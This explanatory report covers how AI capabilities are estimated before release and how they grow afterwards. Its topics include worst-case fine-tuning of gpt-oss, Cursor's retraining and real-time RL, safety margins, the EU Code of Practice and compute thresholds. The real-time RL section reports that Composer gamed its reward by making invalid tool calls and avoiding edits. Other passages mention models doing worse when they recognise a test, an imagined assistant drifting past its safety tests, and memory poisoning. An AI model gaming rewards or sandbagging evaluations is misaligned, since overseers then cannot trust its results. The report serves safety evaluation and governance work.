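OpenAI has also developed a way to simulate a model's deployment before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examined 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 cases, compared with 7 for predictions based on deliberately challenging prompts. Thirteen is a small sample, but this kind of test is much closer to what the GPT-4o update needed than another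 test for dangerous knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Added capability is a bigger worry with open weights, because the developer cannot recall them after release. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Its researchers had first tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a capable attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the level of concern.

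They gave the model a web browser and trained it on biology tasks. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They also tested a version of the model that no longer refused requests.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the researchers also compared the model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

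On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data for that task. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. Most of its improvement came from using a browser and no longer refusing requests, so the extra training seems to have taught it fairly little biology.

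In cybersecurity, training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and training on hacking did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

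OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competitors. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because they used small training sets and simple scaffolds and did not try more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually make open models dangerous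 without any single release looking like a large step.

METR (2025) reviewed the methodology and made 17 recommendations, 9 of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would make a model "High". This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, which involved finding errors in protocols. METR also noted that the review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights.

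### How much a well-funded company can add

Cursor, a well-funded company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has since retrained an open-weight model for programming and sells the result as a product. It based this model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that closely imitate real Cursor sessions. The table compares Composer 2's results with those of the original model, as measured by Cursor and by Moonshot.

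| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, the retrained model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and nearly matched GPT-5.4 (63.9). The benchmark favours this model because Cursor drew the tasks from its own engineers' work and trained the model with the same tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears if one uses Moonshot's figure for the original model. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is more than 10 points whichever figure one uses. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi's weights and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

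Cursor gained much more from retraining than OpenAI did in cybersecurity. The two cases differ in field and base model, but Cursor also did the extra pretraining that Wallace and colleagues had not tried. The gpt-oss results are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a determined company could achieve than as an upper bound.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Interconnects argues that it mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can do more than millions of worked examples. If that is right, thorough fine-tuning before release should reveal much of what others could later achieve. Cursor's results fit this view less well. In its training run, reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its chance of at least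 one success in many attempts. If the training had only made the model more consistent, that chance would have stayed about the same.

By 2026, worst-case fine-tuning had become standard advice. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before an open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that developers need to analyse the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

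Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that later training has less to build on. The Singapore document cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning than methods applied after pretraining did. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores, so a partial reduction may not be enough. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool.

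### Models that keep learning in use

In all of these cases, training stops and leaves a snapshot that somebody could test. Continual learning would remove that stopping point, because the model would keep updating its weights in response to what happens during use. Companies want this so that, for example, a coding assistant could learn about a new software library or stop repeating a mistake that its users keep correcting.

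Most deployed models do not learn continually. Goemans and colleagues say the main reason is catastrophic forgetting, which means that a neural network tends to get worse at old tasks when it learns a new one. The same weights store old and new knowledge, so an adjustment that helps with one can damage the other. Those weights also store the effects of safety training, which could fade in the same way. At present, developers can apply safety training after the model has learned nearly everything else. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning would take away the advantage of this order.

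Memory features work without further training. When Claude recalls an earlier chat, it reads notes from a separate database and its weights stay frozen, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The notes can still change what the system does. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that false or malicious entries in a memory can carry errors from one session to the next, even after the model has passed its safety tests. It recommends keeping versions of memories as well as of models, so that an operator can restore either. Bad notes are easy to delete, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights.

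With continual learning, the tested weights *w*₀ would change over time to *w*(*t*), and a model that learned separately from each customer would have many different sets of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, which works with security researchers and gradually becomes better at exploiting software flaws. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it refuses less often. After six months, the original capability and refusal test results no longer describe the assistant that people are using, although nobody has attacked it or released a new version.

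Testing more often would help only partly, because the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them. It would also be unclear when a new version begins. One proposal is to limit how much a model may change from the version that was tested, and to require a new evaluation when it crosses that limit. Nobody has yet worked out how to measure that change in a way that reflects how dangerous the model has become.

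In January 2026, the Oxford post judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still fairly far off. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise say that learning within a conversation and through stored memories is widespread, but that changing a model's weights after deployment is still a research topic. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* reported on a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder calls continual learning central to the company's research, though DeepSeek had not confirmed that the transcript was genuine.

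Cursor has come closer than most developers to training a model continuously after release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result and deploys it. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

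The model also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. At another point, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

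Each of these versions is still fixed, if only for a few hours, and Cursor checks before release that it has not become significantly worse. This check can catch a drop in coding quality, but it is not designed to find a new dangerous ability. A five-hour cycle also leaves no time for the weeks of testing that usually come before a major release.

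## Estimating before release what a model could later do

Before release, testers can try the methods that could raise a model's score afterwards. They give the model a good scaffold and useful tools, fine-tune it and allow it plenty of tokens, so that the measured *C*₀ comes close to what skilled users will manage later. This elicitation solves only part of the problem with testing at release, because the safety margin *m* has to cover any capability the testers miss, and the developer still has to estimate how much that is.

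### How hard testers should try

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes elicitation as finding the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. This is lower than the highest possible score, because testers can always find another improvement. Putting in more effort than any likely attacker would is, according to the paper, probably too conservative and a poor use of testers' time. The paper does not settle how much effort is enough.

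Goemans and colleagues also suggest matching the effort to a particular attacker, by asking what somebody with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A test based on a novice might use an off-the-shelf agent and a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens, while one based on an intelligence agency would need a purpose-built scaffold and a much larger budget. One way to judge what an attacker would spend, which AISI credits to its partner Irregular, is to divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the token budget grows, this figure first falls, because more attempts succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is roughly what a criminal trying to save money would pay for each success, though a government might be willing to pay far more.

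Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how AI developers in this industry group estimate what a model could later do. Some keep a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Testers work with the staff who did the post-training, who know what the model responds to. They also sort the model's failures by cause. A failure caused by a badly worded prompt is easy to fix, so it is weak evidence of a limit in the model, whereas one that persists across many prompts and tools may reflect a real limit.

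How much a failed test proves depends on how good the attempt was. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats this as a question of probability. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure brings out an ability in a model that has it, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports the ability in a model that lacks it. By Bayes' rule, when the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability change by a factor of

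(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability before testing, and the procedure never raises a false alarm (*q*₀ = 0). If skilled testers have a 90% chance of detecting the ability when it is present (*q*₁ = 0.9), finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If a crude scaffold gives *q*₁ = 0.3, the probability only falls to about 41%. To estimate *q*₁, testers need a reference model that they know has the ability, which they don't have if no model has yet shown it.

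### METR's experiment of March 2024

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much a competent tester would still miss. It built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of GPT-4: the raw pretrained model, OpenAI's first release, and the June 2023 update.

METR also built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first could only run Bash commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

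The agents attempted 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service or answering hard science questions using a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the final score and hacking only 2%. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

With the simplest scaffold, the raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the scaffold then raised the score from 30% to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Each score had an error range of 6 points either way, so if those errors are independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points.

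METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent. An evaluator who tests a model before its training is finished could greatly underestimate what it could later do. The choice of scaffold can also lower scores by accident. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

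METR's figures could be too high or too low. They may be too high because METR picked tasks of a difficulty that would separate its agents, which tends to exaggerate the gaps between them, and spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left out many obvious techniques, so the possible gains may be larger than it measured. Dangerous tasks may also be further from what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, which would leave more easy gains for others. METR expected that substantial further improvement was possible.

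METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have added little. The models that AISI ran on its hacking tasks in 2026 were still improving at 50 million tokens. The 2024 estimate of 8 points therefore leaves out the effect of larger token budgets, which may now be the largest source of later gains.

### Scores that rose afterwards

Several published scores have turned out far too low. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples from hacking. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, and 24% on advanced memory corruption. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another benchmark, InterCode-CTF, five weeks of work raised the reported score from 40% to 92%. Petrov and Volkov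 attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but the benchmark's paper dates from 2023, before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so part of the rise may come from a better model.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research wanted to see whether outsiders could find such gains sooner. In March 2025 they held a two-day hacking contest for AI agents and human teams, with $7,500 in prizes. Based on how one of their own agents performed, they set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half of the 20 challenges. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19.

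More engineering did not obviously help in that contest. One team spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, another spent 17, and Palisade entered ordinary Claude Code with a suitable prompt. All three agents solved 19 challenges. In a second contest, about two thirds of the 62 challenges required the agent to interact with other machines. The 500-hour agent solved 20, and Palisade's Claude Code entry, which was not set up for such interaction, solved 5. The contests compared whole agents rather than different scaffolds around one model, so they don't isolate the systems gain. But they suggest that a scaffold can look fully adequate on one set of tasks and fail badly on another.

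A model's score can change on retesting even if the first testers missed nothing. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimates for OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 29% and 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to a new set of tasks and random noise, and only to a small extent to new testing software. GPT-5's new confidence interval, 117 to 480 minutes, includes the old estimate. These revisions provide little evidence about capability gained after release, but they show how uncertain the starting point *C*₀ can be.

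AISI's results are better evidence of missed capability, because it kept the weights fixed and changed only the token budget. Working with Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of its hacking tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could cross a danger threshold.

### The safety margin as a sum

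The margin in the release rule *C*₀ + *m* < *T* has to cover two things. One is the gain *g* that the developer expects from later enhancements, and the other is an allowance *u* for uncertainty, both in the test score and in the estimate of the gain. The developer should then proceed only if

*C*₀ + *g* + *u* < *T*.

Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 50 points and a model scores 35. The developer adds 8 points for the gain it expects later and 5 for uncertainty. The total is 48, so the model passes. If somebody then publishes a scaffold that adds 12 points instead of 8, the total becomes 52 and the model fails.

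The model has not become dangerous at that point, since 35 + 12 is 47, but the developer no longer has a reason to think it will stay below 50. The allowance of 5 might have come from an error of 3 points in the test score and an independent error of 4 points in the expected gain, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. Measuring the new scaffold precisely could remove the second error, but the total would still be 35 + 12 + 3 = 50, which is not below the threshold and includes nothing for gains from the next scaffold.

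The result depends heavily on *u*. METR's experiment also produced an expected gain of 8 points, but with an uncertainty of about 8.5. With those figures, the model in the example would have failed from the start, at 51.5.

More testing can reduce some of the uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises that when the confidence interval of a result overlaps the threshold, testers should collect a larger sample before drawing a conclusion. A larger sample makes the estimate of *C*₀ more precise, but it doesn't improve the estimate of *g*, which depends on what people will invent. The paper also recommends a margin, especially where a developer intends to publish the weights.

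The sum also assumes that a gain of ten points means the same thing everywhere on the scale and for every model, which is often false. A model that already solves 90% of the tasks can gain at most 10 points, however good the new scaffold is. Newer models tend to gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a value of *g* taken from last year's model will often be too low. Testers who have elicited *C*₀ more thoroughly should add less for *g*, because otherwise they count the same gain twice. A developer therefore has to explain where its margin comes from. Company policies include such margins, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 25% for describing how it accounts for post-training enhancements.

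### The European standard

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI includes both elicitation and the margin. The European Commission calls the Code a "voluntary tool" that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant chapter covers the most advanced models and what the Code calls systemic risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and large-scale cyberattacks.

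Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of under-elicitation by using at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools or fine-tuning the model. Companies must at least match the elicitation ability of the misusers relevant to the risk being assessed. They must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. Expected use includes products that are planned or under consideration. It also includes products built on similar models, if the company knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way.

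The first requirement follows the same idea as the Google DeepMind paper, and how demanding it is depends largely on whom a company considers a relevant misuser. For theft of model weights, the Code describes an attacker comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros. Appendix 3.2 has no such figures. Each company defines the relevant misusers when it writes its risk scenarios, so two companies could assume very different misusers when testing similar models and both claim to meet the standard.

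Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that accounts for possible "capability improvements after the time of assessment", under-elicitation, and safeguards that people may get around. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. In the notation above, later improvements belong to *g* and most of the rest to *u*. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk, and does not prescribe a formula or a minimum size.

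Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it has to act before proceeding, for instance by restricting access or adding safeguards. A model that passes today because it scores 48, below the threshold of 50, could fall under this clause if a better scaffold is clearly coming.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies' reports on their testing against Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that hacking tests had flexible token limits and that some weapons-related tests counted the best of five attempts. Both are simple ways to use more inference compute.

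### Where the estimate breaks down

Tests before release cannot include elicitation methods that have not been invented yet. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these methods often improve rapidly just after a new model comes out, so an ability that was out of reach at launch may become accessible months later. The Forum adds that attackers might combine models with different strengths, such as one that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at carrying them out. Testing either model alone would miss what the two can do together.

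A single long agent run costs fairly little. AISI paid about $10 on average for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of its 71 shorter hacking tasks would cost about $3,600, which any leading developer can afford. Repeating the tests for several scaffolds and fine-tuned versions raises the cost, and lengthening the tasks raises it much faster. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software in one Epoch AI benchmark. At the rate of AISI's most expensive runs, each such attempt would cost up to $1,200.

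Time is often scarcer than money. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing a model near a threshold for the specific skills an attacker lacks takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That minimum is shorter than the five weeks spent by the team that reached 92% on InterCode-CTF, which was working on only one benchmark. Outside testers also have limited staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements may appear some time after a model's release, or not at all.

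The tests can also be too easy. The longest task in AISI's set of shorter hacking tests takes a person 12 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the tests could no longer measure where the models' reliability would begin to drop. When a model reaches the top of the scale, more elicitation can't raise its score, and adding a margin to that score means very little.

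Testers also lack the special assets that some governments hold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities to build tests around these assets. Such tests could help estimate what a model could do with one government's assets, but those assets are so specific that the results would be hard to apply to another government's.

Models may do worse in tests than they could, for instance because they recognise the test. Testers who check their procedure on a reference model that does not behave this way would be too confident in the procedure.

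### Forecasting later gains

Some of these gaps could be filled by estimating what testers are unable to measure. Inference gain is the best candidate, because the token budget is a single number that testers can raise step by step while they record the score. They can then extend the curve beyond the budget they could afford. AISI found that success rates on its hacking tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. If *b* is that number and *B*₀ is the largest budget tested, the expected score at a larger budget *B* is

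*C*(*B*) = *C*₀ + *b* · log₂(*B*/*B*₀).

Scaffolds cannot be plotted in this way. A designer might add a debugger, a better memory or a second model that checks the work, and these additions are not amounts of a single quantity. Past scaffolds give a rough idea of how large such gains can be, as in the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected, but not of when the next one will arrive. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider forecasting most promising for inference gains and harder for systems gains. They point out that even the present level of asset gains is difficult to establish.

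Some evidence supports the pattern that the inference forecast relies on. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, and AISI saw no plateau.

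But the pattern does not hold everywhere. On a 32-step network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that both the oldest and the newest of their five models leveled off, with the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, doing so at a high but incomplete score. The slope also changes between model generations, so a developer cannot safely assume that a new model will have the same slope as an older one. AISI estimates that hacking progress across models released over the past year looks about 60% steeper when each model gets 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

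Testers can at least check whether a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget they test. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below one point weak. Every model they tested was above that level on the hacking tasks and on TerminalBench. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped solving new tasks, and to find ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones.

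Forecasts of agent performance have a mixed record. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) checked six forecasting methods against the results of 38 earlier models. Using the method they chose, they predicted that at the beginning of 2026 simple agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. This 33-point gap is much larger than the differences Liu and Han found between good coding scaffolds, which makes sense if most of the gain comes from having a competent scaffold at all. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out recent advances in inference scaling. They were also predicting the scores of future models, whereas whoever decides on a release needs to know how much one particular model could still gain.

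Forecasters who follow the field closely have also underestimated AI capabilities. Petrov and Volkov expected AI agents to solve half of their challenges, but the best agents solved nearly all. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member revisits predictions for 2026 made on 14 January of that year. About a month later, the predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

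Goemans and colleagues say that safety decisions cannot yet rely much on forecasting. Measure 1.1 of the Code does require companies to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. These forecasts help companies prepare safeguards for the next model, but are little help in estimating how much a released one will improve.

A more modest use of a forecast is to decide how long a test result should count. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time. Suppose the model in the earlier example scored 35 with 50 million tokens and gains 4 points each time the number of tokens doubles. An attacker who can afford 200 million tokens gets two doublings, which produce the expected gain of 8 points in that example. If the threshold is 50 and the developer allows 5 points for uncertainty, there is room for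 a gain of just under 10 points, which would take about 280 million tokens. If the price of tokens halves every year, the same attacker can afford that many after six months, so the developer should test the model again before then. A new scaffold could bring that date forward without warning.

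## Which models and modifiers the rules cover

Duties such as thorough elicitation and a safety margin apply only to developers whose models a law covers. The EU and California both determine coverage mainly by training compute. A developer can therefore tell early whether a new model will be covered, but most improvements after release don't affect its coverage.

### Counting training compute

Regulators usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, a developer can estimate it from the number of parameters (the weights) and the amount of text:

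training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 8.3 × 10^12).

The developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the training used. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, reports a training stage that ran 16 chips for about three hours at 30% of their maximum speed, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

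The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method of estimating training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Meeting that standard takes careful records. For example, the *Thomson* estimate for the larger model, 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, is about 2.2 times what its developers would have obtained by assuming 30% chip use throughout.

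*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using training compute as the measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Companies plan and pay for large training runs in advance, so they know the approximate figure before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold falls on companies that can afford to comply. A benchmark score, by contrast, isn't available until the model is finished, and it depends on the tester's scaffold and token budget.

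### What the EU and California count

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The basic level includes duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission's indicative criterion for this level is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

Stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, can contest this presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It cannot rely on its safeguards to show this. The Commission advises providers to include the model's expected tool use in their argument. Features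 of the surrounding system can therefore count in the assessment, but this procedure covers only models already above the threshold.

The Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 figure, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for testing and failed experiments. It also excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one, so a small model can have abilities that took far more compute to create than its own total shows.

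A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP has to keep track of the model's total training compute throughout its life, because the Commission treats the provider's own later versions as the same model. For example, a provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24 would cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

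California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies later.

| | EU presumption of systemic risk | California definition of a frontier model |
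|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Developer's later training | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned separately |
| Inference compute spent by users | Does not count | Does not count |
| Can a developer contest it? | Yes, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk | No equivalent procedure |

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on rules for inference, accordingly describes present-day compute governance as governance of training only.

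### A better model with the same total

Take the model above, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Somebody connects it to a new set of tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, meaning that the tools help as much as five times the training compute would. On the tasks where this gain holds, the model performs like one trained with

5 × (5 × 10^24) = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could improve enough after training to match one trained with 2.5 × 10^25, which is two and a half times the EU threshold. The presumption still would not apply, because the model's actual training compute is half the threshold. If the improvement came from fine-tuning that used 0.1% of the original compute, the total would rise only to 5.005 × 10^24. In California, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could similarly match one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 and remain outside the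 definition.

The example overstates the problem somewhat. A compute-equivalent gain measured on coding tasks does not make a model better at everything, whereas extra training compute usually improves it more broadly. The most advanced models can also use the new tools, so the improved model may still be well behind them. This matters in the EU because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time.

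A rule that covers only the leading models can miss a model that has become dangerous, even when the rule works as intended, because the level of capability needed to cause harm does not rise when better models appear. If a certain level of hacking skill is enough to attack a hospital, a model that reaches it through better tools is as useful to an attacker as one that reaches it through training.

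### The Commission's power to designate a model

The Commission can extend the stricter duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP by designating it as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. It must conclude, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's size, training data and number of users, as well as evaluations that consider its autonomy and the tools it can access. A large gain in capability from tools could therefore count in favour of designation.

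The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its designation decision. Under Article 52, the provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after that decision, and must give new reasons that have arisen since then.

The Commission has been able to designate models under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but does not appear to have done so yet. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the Commission had designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that regulates large online services. That decision does not classify any of the models behind ChatGPT under the AI Act.

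ESM3 is a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk despite this modest compute, partly because of the kinds of data it takes in and produces. ESM3 would first have to count as a general-purpose model, which would require an exception to the Commission's usual test because it produces proteins rather than language or pictures.

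Designation depends on the Commission noticing that a model has improved. In principle, a model that matches the most advanced ones falls under the stricter rules whatever its training compute. But a capability score alone cannot trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. For now, only the compute threshold and certain large modifications trigger it. If a provider learns that a scaffold makes its smaller model much more capable, it does not have to notify the Commission on that ground.

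### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many capability gains after release come from companies that did not build the original model. The Commission calls a company that changes somebody else's model a downstream modifier. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

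For the model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the line is about 1.7 × 10^24. A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a substitute:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it does not.

The substitute limits can be much stricter than a limit based on the original model's actual compute. If the modifier in the example does not know how much compute the original took, its limit falls from 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^22, one-fiftieth as much. Not knowing the original compute also matters in real projects. The 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the *Thomson* estimate would exceed a third of the original compute only if the starting model took less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

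The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of data takes more compute with a larger model. A fixed limit would have let people change a small model much more than a large one before becoming providers.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out all the systemic-risk duties.

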